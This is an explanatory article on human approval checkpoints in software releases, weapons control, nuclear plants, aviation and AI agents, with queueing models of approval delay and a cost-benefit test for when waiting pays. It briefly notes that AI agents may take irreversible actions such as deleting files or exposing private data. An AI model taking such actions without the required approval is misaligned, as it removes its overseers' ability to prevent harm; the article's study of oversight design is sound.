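# Human approval steps in software and weapons control: why they slow systems and why they are kept

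## What is a human checkpoint?

A human checkpoint, or approval step, is a point where an automated process stops until a named person approves the next action. Software companies require approval before a finished change reaches customers, and armed forces require it before a weapon fires at a target that a computer has found. Developers of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) also use checkpoints, so that an agent needs its user's permission before certain steps. Every checkpoint slows the process, but people accept the delay because they expect the approver to catch mistakes and want somebody to answer for what happens.

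Suppose a programmer at a bank changes the code that calculates overdraft interest. An automated pipeline compiles the program, runs a few thousand tests and has the new version ready for release within ten minutes. The pipeline then stops, because the bank doesn't let people approve their own changes, a rule known as segregation of duties. A colleague has to read the new code and press a button to approve it. If she is at lunch, the change waits until she comes back. Some organisations also require approval from a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the software. The old version keeps running in the meantime, so for most changes the bank loses little by waiting.

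In an air-defence battery, the radar picks up an object coming in fast. A computer works out the object's course, classifies it as a missile, picks an interceptor and puts a recommendation on the operator's screen. This system also waits for someone to press a button, but the missile keeps approaching in the meantime.

### Checkpoints and their neighbours

"Human oversight" is a much broader term than "checkpoint", though people often use it to mean one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for every mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Four other arrangements are easy to confuse with a checkpoint.

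Under supervision with a veto, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The bank's pipeline, for example, could release the new version at once, and an engineer watching the error graphs would halt the release if errors jumped. In review after the event, someone reads through last week's releases, or a board of inquiry studies a missile launch. Their findings may change later decisions but cannot stop the one under review.

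Approval of a whole system happens long before any particular action. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the approval that a 2012 US Department of Defense directive required for autonomous weapons outside its standing limits. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a weapon before formal development began and again before it entered service, but they would have had no part in individual shots.

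Pre-authorisation falls between that kind of sign-off and a checkpoint. A person approves a class of actions in advance, within stated limits, so no single action needs its own approval. The bank might let its pipeline release corrections to help pages without review, and a commander might permit a battery to engage anything that flies like a ballistic missile in one sector for the next hour.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal writers Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. This excludes the official who approved the system years earlier. The writers chose this definition because most regulators think in those terms, but they also call it problematic because people affect an automated system at many points besides the decision itself. For example, the colleague at the bank can judge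 only what the pipeline's designers chose to show her.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for weapons comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorts robotic weapons by how much a person is involved in their actions. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input or interaction. Crootof and colleagues, writing about algorithms in general, call the last category "off the loop".

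The operator can prevent an attack in both of the first two arrangements, but they differ in their default on silence, meaning what the system does if the person does not answer. If the operator of the air-defence battery faints at the console and the battery holds its fire, he was in the loop. If it keeps shooting, he was on the loop. The same test works for a failed radio link or a reviewer with four hundred unread requests. When people are slow to respond, a system that holds on silence is delayed, while one that proceeds takes actions that nobody has examined.

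The same machine can often run with or without a human approving each action. Crootof and colleagues cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found in 2016 that more than thirty states had air, rocket and missile defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode. So "in the loop" better describes a machine's setting at a given moment than the machine itself.

The official American terms only partly match this scheme. Human Rights Watch explains that the 2012 directive used "semi-autonomous" for weapons that campaigners described as having a human in the loop, and "human-supervised autonomous" for those with a human on the loop. The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", meant roughly a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, and it included human-supervised weapons too. Two people arguing about autonomous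 weapons may therefore have different assumptions about whether a human is supervising the weapons.

The person's role can also be nominal. Human Rights Watch count a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision is so limited that it has no effect. They quote Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, as saying that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". Rubber-stamping, or approving without examining, can make a checkpoint ineffective in the same way. The system still halts and stays halted until the person presses the button, but the person presses it without making a judgement.

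### Where the phrase and the practice come from

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally the feedback loop of control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating and measures again. A pilot who holds altitude by hand is part of such a loop. She reads the altimeter, moves the stick and sees the result on the altimeter. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the history of the field from 1940 to 1985 into three phases of fifteen years. In the middle phase, roughly 1955 to 1970, engineers learned to model the whole closed loop with the human operator inside it. The operator in that loop steered continuously and did not approve anything.

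Once computers allowed a machine to run the inner loop by itself for a while, the person's job became giving it instructions and monitoring it, which engineers called supervisory control. At MIT in the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was building a system of this kind, a remote manipulator arm named SUPERMAN. An operator could teach it to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box, then start the whole sequence with one button. He could take over by pulling on the control stick, or press a stop button to keep the arm still until he signalled. If he did neither, the arm carried on, a role for the operator that was later described as being "on the loop".

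This sort of work was common enough to worry people by 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Military planners made the shift from "in the loop" to "on the loop" prominent. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how a system carried out certain decisions. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reported the forecast to a general audience, along with the Air Force's assurance that people would keep the authority and the ability to override.

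Machine-learning researchers used "human in the loop" more loosely, to include people who label data or give feedback used to train a model. A person who tags photographs is in the loop in this sense, even though no action waits for her approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI agent inherits all these roles, because the user has to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as in weapons control, and may also help to train the next model by responding to the agent.

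Stopping for approval is older than most of these terms, and the practice developed in several fields. An airliner at a controlled airport may not take off until a controller clears it. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal procedure for code inspection, in which a small group examined a program against set criteria and a moderator checked the repairs before the work could move on. Custodians of nuclear weapons adopted the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a critical action.

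### The ten levels of automation

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" form a coarse scale. The best-known finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control remote vehicles, and the manipulators and sensors on them, at various degrees of automation. Signals to such vehicles can arrive late and noisy, so it made sense to give parts of the job to a computer at the remote site. The report lists ten levels of how much of a single elementary decision to hand over to the computer. The list has circulated in slightly different wordings. The table follows the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens printed in 2000, with an added column showing what happens if the human doesn't respond.

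| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
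| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

A checkpoint is level 5 on the scale. The bank's pipeline is at this level, and so is the air-defence battery as long as it waits for the crew to press the button. If the crew switch the battery to a mode in which it fires unless they object, it moves to level 6. The change is only one level, but if the operator freezes, the battery now fires instead of holding fire.

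Level 6 systems can differ widely in how long they give a human to stop an action. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 version specifies only a restricted time. An hour is long enough for a real decision, but half a second is less than most people need to understand what is on the screen. A system that allows only half a second therefore works at level 7, even if its manual says a human can stop the action.

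The ten levels influenced designers for many years. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes its own table of levels. But the ten-level scale mainly measures who has the authority to decide, and it reduces a whole task to one number. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens tried to fix this by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own level of automation, from low to high.

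This model shows that the two examples differ in how much analysis the person does. In the air-defence battery, the radar and computer acquire and analyse nearly all the information. The computer also proposes the decision, and the launch runs automatically after approval. The operator is involved only at one point in the third stage, relying on a symbol on a screen. At the bank, the pipeline gathers test results, flags failures and will carry out the release, but the colleague does most of the analysis and can open the code to read what it does.

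If the battery's computer has mistaken an airliner for a missile, its recommendation may look much the same as a correct one, and an operator who sees nothing else has little reason to refuse it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, makes refusal even less likely, but in this case the screen may show no other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, arguing that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

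### Measuring what a checkpoint costs and gives

**Latency** is the time from the moment an action is ready to the moment it is carried out. At the bank, it includes the time the colleague spends at lunch and reading, but not the ten minutes of compiling and testing.

**Time budget** is the time between detecting a situation and the last moment at which a response still works. Say a radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If an interceptor has to leave at least 10 seconds before that, the time budget is 40 seconds. A checkpoint is feasible only if

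preparation time + latency ≤ time budget.

After 5 seconds for tracking and classification, at most 35 seconds remain for the operator's decision and the launch command. The bank's interest calculation has no comparable limit, but a change that closes a security hole does if attackers already know about the hole.

**Catch rate** is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. If 10 of 200 changes would do damage and the reviewer stops 4 of them, her catch rate is 40 per cent. The catch rate does not reflect the needless delay to the other 190 changes, or any harmless change she rejected by mistake. It is also hard to measure, because harmful changes that she missed and nobody later traced are left out of the count, so the measured rate is higher than the true one.

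**Reversibility** means how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo an action. The bank can restore the old code within minutes, then correct the interest it charged in the meantime. Nobody can undo an interceptor's strike on an airliner. Some software actions are also irreversible, and Mitchell and colleagues list several that AI agents may take, such as deleting files or making private data public. There is less reason to wait for approval when an action is easy to undo, provided somebody notices the damage in time.

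**Accountability** means that an identifiable person can be asked to explain a decision and can bear consequences for it. An approval log with a name in it identifies the person, but whether she can explain the decision depends on what she saw and how long she had. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that people may play in an automated system, and they treat accountability as separate from correcting errors. Another role is friction, where the person is there to slow the process down, and for that purpose latency is a benefit.

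## How does one approval step slow a whole system?

### Deciding and waiting

The colleague at the bank may need ten minutes to read a change. If she was at lunch and then had other changes to read, this one may have waited two hours before she opened it. Its latency is then two hours and ten minutes, and reading takes up less than a tenth of that. If she read this change twice as fast, she would finish only five minutes sooner.

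Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, split the delay more finely. They studied operators who supervise several drones at once. A drone waits while the operator solves its problem. It also waits while she is busy with another drone, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. And it waits when she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They estimate how many drones one person can handle as

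drones = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1,

where neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention. Suppose a drone can run alone for ten minutes and the operator needs one minute to deal with each problem. With no waiting she could handle 11 drones. If each drone also waits four minutes for her attention, she can handle 3.

In one simulation, including waiting time in the calculation cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent. The largest part of the waiting came from operators losing track of what was going on. The number still fell by 36 per cent when the operator only had to step in for exceptions, although that level of automation should have removed most of the queueing.

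### Why the wait explodes near full load

Suppose the colleague is the bank's only reviewer and can complete six reviews an hour, at ten minutes each on average. If requests reach her at random, the average time from request to approval is

T = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of reviews she can complete in an hour and λ is the number of requests that arrive in an hour. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, a course note, divides this total into the review itself, 1/μ, and the time in the queue, λ/(μ(μ − λ)). The table works this out for three illustrative workloads.

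| Requests per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Queue | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min |
| 5 | 83% | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 min | 10 min | 200 min |

Between the last two rows her workload grows by 14 per cent and the total time more than triples.

This kind of queue is called *M/M/1*, and the textbook chapter *The M/M/1 system* derives the formula in a few lines. When a new request arrives, the reviewer already has L requests on average. Each of those takes 1/μ, as does the new one, so T = L/μ + 1/μ. Little's law is L = λT, where L is the average number of requests in the system, λ is the arrival rate, and T is the average time each request spends there. Substituting λT for L and solving for T gives T = 1/(μ − λ).

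Little's law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of service. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains why the law is true: each request counted in the queue is also adding to the total waiting time at that moment. If a team has 30 open requests and receives 10 a day, it can work out that a request takes about three days, without timing any of them.

The steep rise comes from randomness. If requests arrived exactly every ten and a half minutes and every review took exactly ten, nobody would queue, although the reviewer would be busy 95 per cent of the time. Real requests arrive in bursts, and she can't use quiet periods to work ahead. If a burst leaves her three requests behind and new ones arrive at 3 an hour, the queue shrinks by three requests an hour and she catches up in about an hour. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, it shrinks by only 0.3 an hour,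 so catching up takes about ten hours, and other bursts will probably arrive before she finishes.

The formula holds for a single reviewer who takes requests in order. Requests must arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Nobody may give up waiting. Arrivals must also stay below capacity, because otherwise the queue grows without limit and there is no average to calculate. Actual reviewers break most of these conditions, for example by going home at night and taking urgent requests first. The 200 minutes is also a long-run average, and a reviewer who began every morning with an empty queue wouldn't reach it in one day. The exact figures are therefore a rough guide at best, but according to *The M/M/1 system*, delays rise sharply near full load in almost every queueing system.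 Times also vary widely. Under the same assumptions, about one request in seven takes more than twice the average time.

How much review times vary matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, use a more general formula:

average time in queue = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. If all reviews take the same time, c² is 0 and the queue is half as long as in the table, where c² is 1.

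They apply the formula to work that an AI system drafts and a person checks, where some errors get past the check and need long repairs later. In their example, a task takes an hour of human time by hand and 51 minutes with AI, including repairs, but the times with AI vary far more. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of about 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The queue is shorter with AI only above roughly 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual team is close to overload. These numbers come from a model and nobody has measured them in a workplace, but they show that a lower average review time does not guarantee a shorter queue.

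A second reviewer can cut the delay by much more than half. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed control system for AI agents, uses the standard formula for several reviewers who share one queue. For two reviewers at the bank and 5.7 requests an hour, the formula gives a total of about 13 minutes, down from 200 with one reviewer. Each reviewer would then have no request to review for more than half of her time. Besanson concludes that an organisation has to consider how many approvers it employs when it decides which actions need approval.

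### Batches and repeated questions

A change advisory board that meets once a week delays changes even when it has few to review. If changes become ready at random times, they wait an average of 3.5 days for the next meeting, and one that just misses a meeting waits seven. If the board sends a change back with a question, that adds another week.

High volume makes this worse. O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* notes that large organisations often have dozens or even hundreds of changes a day, too many for a weekly meeting. If there were 40 each working day, a board that met for two hours a week would have 36 seconds for each of the week's 200 changes. Most would either get no real examination or wait for a later meeting.

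AI agents tend to have the opposite problem, with many short waits in one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that has to stop for approval every ten steps stops about 20 times in a 200-step task. If each approval takes three minutes, the user may hardly notice any single wait, but together they add an hour, possibly to a task that needed ten minutes of computing. Three minutes is optimistic for a person with other things to do. If one request in twenty has to wait an hour because that person is in a meeting, the expected delay roughly doubles.

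Approval delays add up when the agent needs the answer to one step before it can begin the next. If the steps don't depend on each other, the agent can do other work while it waits or ask the user several questions at once.

### The ceiling on speed-up

Suppose a programmer takes 90 minutes to write a change and a colleague takes 30 minutes to review it, with no queue, for a total of 120 minutes. A coding tool that makes the writing ten times faster cuts the total to 9 + 30 = 39 minutes, which is about 3.1 times faster. Even if the writing took no time at all, the review would still take 30 minutes, so no tool for writing code can make the whole job more than 4 times faster.

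This is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl. In its usual form,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Here p is 0.75 and s is 10.

Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run one after another. He argued that effort spent on parallel processing, which uses many processors at once, was wasted unless this sequential part became faster by nearly as much. Computer engineers later objected that people give faster machines bigger problems, and that the sequential part needn't grow with the problem. This objection applies less to approval, because a programmer who produces more code also gives the reviewer more to read.

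The ceiling of 4 also depends on the reviewer being free whenever a change arrives. If the programmer finishes a change every 90 minutes and starts the next one immediately, the queueing formula gives an average of 45 minutes in review, so 135 minutes pass from the start of writing to approval. With a tool that cuts writing to 36 minutes, the reviewer is busy 83 per cent of the time and review takes an average of three hours. The team completes 2.5 times as many changes, but the average time from start to approval rises to 216 minutes. If writing takes less than 30 minutes, the reviewer can't keep up and the queue keeps growing.

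When only some actions need approval, their share largely determines the average. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) sets this out for AI agents in finance:

average time = machine time + (share sent to a person × time for human review).

The paper gives no measured values, so this example assumes that every case takes 30 seconds of machine time and one in ten also needs a four-hour human review. The average is then 24.5 minutes per case, although nine in ten cases finish in 30 seconds and the rest take just over four hours. Making the machine ten times faster would cut the average by 27 seconds, while halving the share of cases sent to a person would cut it by 12 minutes.

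### How people adapt to the delay

People who know that approval takes days change how they work, often in ways that add more delay. If a board takes 3.5 days whether it reviews one change or ten, a programmer has good reason to save up ten and submit them together. According to *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, heavyweight approval tends to produce larger, less frequent releases, each with a bigger effect on the live system.

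A large release takes longer to review, and when it fails, someone has to find which of its changes caused the failure. IT Revolution, a publisher of books on managing technology, points to research cited by the product-development writer Don Reinertsen, in which smaller batches moved through development faster and had fewer defects. DORA's *Working in small batches* recommends pieces of work that take between a few hours and a couple of days. A team that follows this advice but needs approval from a board that meets weekly would spend longer waiting for approval than doing the work.

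Changes also become outdated while they wait for approval. The bank's pipeline tested the overdraft code against the rest of the system as it stood on Monday. By Friday, other teams have released changes, so Monday's tests may no longer show whether the code works with the current system. Similarly, the price of a ticket may change while an AI agent waits for permission to buy it.

Meanwhile the programmer has started something else. If the reviewer has a question on Friday, the programmer has to remember Monday's work, answer, and then return to the new task. By Little's law, the average number of changes awaiting approval equals the number submitted per day times the average wait in days. If a team submits five changes a day, lengthening approval from one day to four raises the number waiting from 5 to 20.

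Each extra minute a reviewer spends on one change delays everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that a reviewer who takes this delay into account will check less as the queue grows. In one of their examples, she at first passes without a check any draft that she thinks has less than an 11 per cent chance of containing an error. When riskier drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, she raises that limit to 33 per cent. Their reviewer is never tired or careless, though real ones can be both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation would slow the system down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

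### When a late answer is useless

In most of these examples, the delay does harm, but the result is still useful when it arrives. The bank gets its corrected interest calculation on Friday instead of Monday, and the correction still works. A result that arrives after the time budget has run out is useless. An interceptor launched too late is wasted, however carefully the operator examined the target.

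Sometimes nobody knows when the time budget ends. Suppose attackers know about a hole in the bank's software and have a 2 per cent chance of exploiting it on any given day. If the repair waits 3.5 days for the board, there is about a 7 per cent chance that it will come too late. Most such delays will do no harm, so the danger is easy to overlook.

Besanson calls human approval "structurally too slow" when the expected wait is longer than the period in which the action can be undone without mounting cost. That test is too lenient for a hard deadline, because some waits can be too long even when the average is acceptable. In the single-reviewer model, 37 per cent of answers come late when the average time to approval equals the deadline.

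Besanson's own example is an AI agent that needs a manager's approval for purchase orders of €50,000 or more. If the manager doesn't respond within 600 seconds, the system treats the order as denied. If three orders arrived each hour and one manager handled them at the bank reviewer's pace of six an hour, about 61 per cent would exceed the limit, according to the formula. The real figure would be somewhat lower, since expired orders would leave the queue, but the agent would still lose many orders that the manager would have approved.

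Denying the order is a sensible default here because the company can usually place it again tomorrow. The air-defence battery has no safe default, because holding fire when nobody answers lets the missile through.

Adding staff can prevent a fatal delay only if the delay comes from waiting in a queue. In the earlier missile example, at most 35 seconds remained for the operator's decision and the launch command. If the operator is busy with another target for those 35 seconds, a second operator solves the problem. But if confirming that the object isn't an airliner takes a minute, ten operators can't do it in time either, and any approval given before the deadline is for a target nobody has properly checked.

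## When do safety-critical systems wait for a person, and when do they act alone?

### A test for whether waiting pays

Waiting for a person makes sense when the harm she is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of waiting. As a formula, a checkpoint pays when

p·q·L > D + f·V.

On the left, p is the chance that an action is harmful, q is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and L is the loss avoided when she stops one. On the right, D is the cost of the delay and of her labour, f is the chance that she refuses a sound action, and V is the value lost if she does. The exact last term is (1 − p)·f·V, because she can only make this mistake when the action is sound, but the correction hardly changes the result when p is small.

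Suppose 2 per cent of the changes to the bank's interest code are harmful, and each harmful one costs £100,000 in corrections and compensation. Review costs £200 per change in delay and labour. The reviewer also refuses 1 in 100 sound changes, and each refusal loses the bank £10,000, which adds about £100 per change. The right-hand side is therefore about £300.

| Situation | Average loss avoided per change | Cost per change | Does the checkpoint pay? |
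|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 50% of harmful changes | £1,000 | £300 | Yes |
| Reviewer catches 5% | £100 | £300 | No |
| Reviewer catches 50%, but a quick rollback cuts the loss to £5,000 | £50 | £300 | No |

If the loss is £100,000, the checkpoint breaks even when the reviewer catches 15 per cent of harmful changes. With the quick rollback, even a reviewer who caught every harmful change would save only £100 per change, so the bank would do better to release at once and have an engineer watch the error graphs.

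The cost of delay depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the earlier queueing example, the average time to approval rose from 20 minutes to 200 as the reviewer's workload rose from half of capacity to almost full capacity. If each hour of waiting costs the bank £100, those three extra hours double the cost of the checkpoint to £600, and the reviewer has to catch 30 per cent of harmful changes to justify that cost.

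A deadline can raise D much further, because the cost of missing it includes everything the action would have saved.

### What raises the catch rate

Reviewers catch more errors when they are independent of the person who made the errors. Suppose the programmer at the bank believes that interest starts the day after an overdraft begins, when the bank's terms say the same day. If he checks his own code, he will compare it with that belief and find nothing wrong. A colleague who has read the terms would see the error, but one who learned the rule from him would miss it too. If a reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind half of the harmful changes and catches 80 per cent of the rest, she catches only 40 per cent overall.

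Standards for safety-critical software require more independence as the possible harm grows. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It sets five levels according to how much harm a software failure could do. Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and developers must meet 30 of them "with independence". Level D, where a failure would be a minor problem, has 26 objectives, and only 2 require independence.

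Under DO-178C, software verification is independent when someone other than an item's author verifies it, though a tool can replace that person if it does an equivalent check. The programmer who wrote a piece of code also shouldn't write its test cases, since he could repeat a misreading of the requirements in both.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, including those in chemical plants and heavy machinery. It has four safety integrity levels, which determine how independent a system's assessors must be from the people who built it. At level 1, an independent person is enough. At levels 2 and 3, the requirement depends partly on how new and complex the design is. At level 4, the assessors must belong to an independent organisation with its own management and resources.

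Both standards cover checks on a design, so neither requires a running system to stop for approval. They are good evidence of what engineers think works, but they don't show how well it works, because they don't give the share of errors that independent reviewers catch.

A reviewer also catches more if she has information the machine lacks. The bank's pipeline can test whether new code matches the specification, but the colleague who reviews it may know that the legal team changed the overdraft terms yesterday. However, it can be hard to find a reviewer who is both independent and well informed. Someone from another organisation won't share the team's assumptions but may know too little about the code to spot a subtle error.

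### Thirty minutes without the operators

Some reactor faults develop faster than operators can work out what has gone wrong. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water, the protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling without waiting for approval. Designers have to show that the plant would stay safe for an initial period even if the operators did nothing.

Nuclear safety systems should currently be able to work for about 30 minutes without operator action, according to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The association of Western European nuclear regulators also uses 30 minutes, but counts from the event that causes the fault, while ONR counts from when the operators get the warning. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in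 the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site. In the United States, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set minimum response times for operator actions, but that edition is no longer active.

Suppose an alarm sounds, and the operators need 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and 5 minutes to start a pump. They might finish after 17 minutes, but the designers can't count on them to begin work on the pump before minute 30, so in the safety analysis the pump starts at minute 35. If the reactor needs the water by minute 25, the designers have to make the pump automatic or fit a bigger tank. If the diagnosis took 40 minutes, the designers would assume that the operators begin work on the pump at minute 40.

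ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle, and it was not derived by timing operators. ONR explains that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. Operators can also make a fault worse, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they misunderstood how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

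Expected costs also favour starting emergency cooling without waiting for an operator's approval. Suppose half of all demands for cooling are false alarms, and each needless shutdown costs £1 million in lost electricity. An operator who caught every false alarm would save an average of £500,000 per demand. But if she also refused 1 in 100 genuine demands, and each refusal led to £1 billion of damage, her mistakes would cost an average of £5 million per demand. These figures are illustrative and leave out the harm from the delay itself, which would further weaken the case for requiring approval.

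During the 30 minutes, the operators may still start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or step in if one fails. But ONR expects the design to stop them from switching off a system that is responding correctly while the protection signal is still on. A mistaken operator might therefore start cooling unnecessarily, but shouldn't be able to stop it when the reactor needs it.

ONR accepts shorter times for some simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls, has few possible faults to consider and always responds by stopping the crane. The 30 minutes is mainly for diagnosis, and the driver needs very little time for that. For older plants that don't meet the principle, inspectors judge each claim separately, and the owner has to explain why automation isn't reasonably practicable.

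### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the pilots of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

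TCAS doesn't move the controls, so a pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that the pilot is supposed to respond within five seconds, without asking the air traffic controller first. That leaves no time for anyone to review the manoeuvre.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

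| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews got a TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew got a TCAS advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 22 | The Boeing's crew got an advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller didn't hear them |
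| 8 | The Tupolev's crew got an advisory to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) had issued a command to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard them died.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's accident investigators, includes a simulation showing that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories. The investigators also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

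A human check can do harm when it fails, although people often think of it as a harmless extra layer of safety. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction interfered with an automatic one that was already correct, and the controller had less information than TCAS. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second, and controllers did not yet receive TCAS's advice automatically. The pilots were hardly better placed to judge, since a pilot has, according to BFU, "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

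The rules didn't settle whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, let pilots use their best judgement. The Boeing's operator had based its training on clear FAA advice to follow TCAS. According to the FAA, the investigators believed both crews had done what they were trained to do.

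Controllers still have a place in preventing collisions. The controller in this case was working alone at two radar screens, with his main telephone line out of service for part of the time and a delayed incoming flight to handle. Maintenance had also disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. According to BFU, with that alert he would have had ample time to separate the aircraft, and TCAS would never have become active.

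TCAS also had a weakness in its rules for reversing an advisory. It can reverse one if a crew does the opposite of what it should, but the conditions include a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together, so neither crew got a reversal. Engineers had already developed a software change that would have produced one, and the simulation showed that the reversal would have worked if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

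Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, before the Überlingen collision and in almost identical circumstances. The two aircraft had 677 people on board in total, and both had received proper TCAS advisories.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

A pilot who turns a fighter jet too hard can faint, because the force drains blood from the brain. *Point of Recovery*, an article by Shapiro for a US Air Force magazine, describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "recover" over the radio but could do nothing else. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed.

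The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken control of the student's jet. It uses satellite positioning and a stored terrain map to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. If the system had needed the student's approval, he would have crashed before giving it.

The pilot can override Auto GCAS, so it resembles level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless a person objects. The recovery goes ahead if the pilot is unconscious, but a conscious pilot can stop a manoeuvre he knows is wrong, for instance if he can see that the stored map is out of date.

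Auto GCAS rarely takes over by mistake because it waits until the last moment to pull the aircraft up, by which time a pilot in control would normally have done so already. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so an earlier recovery would interrupt many sound manoeuvres. The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third.

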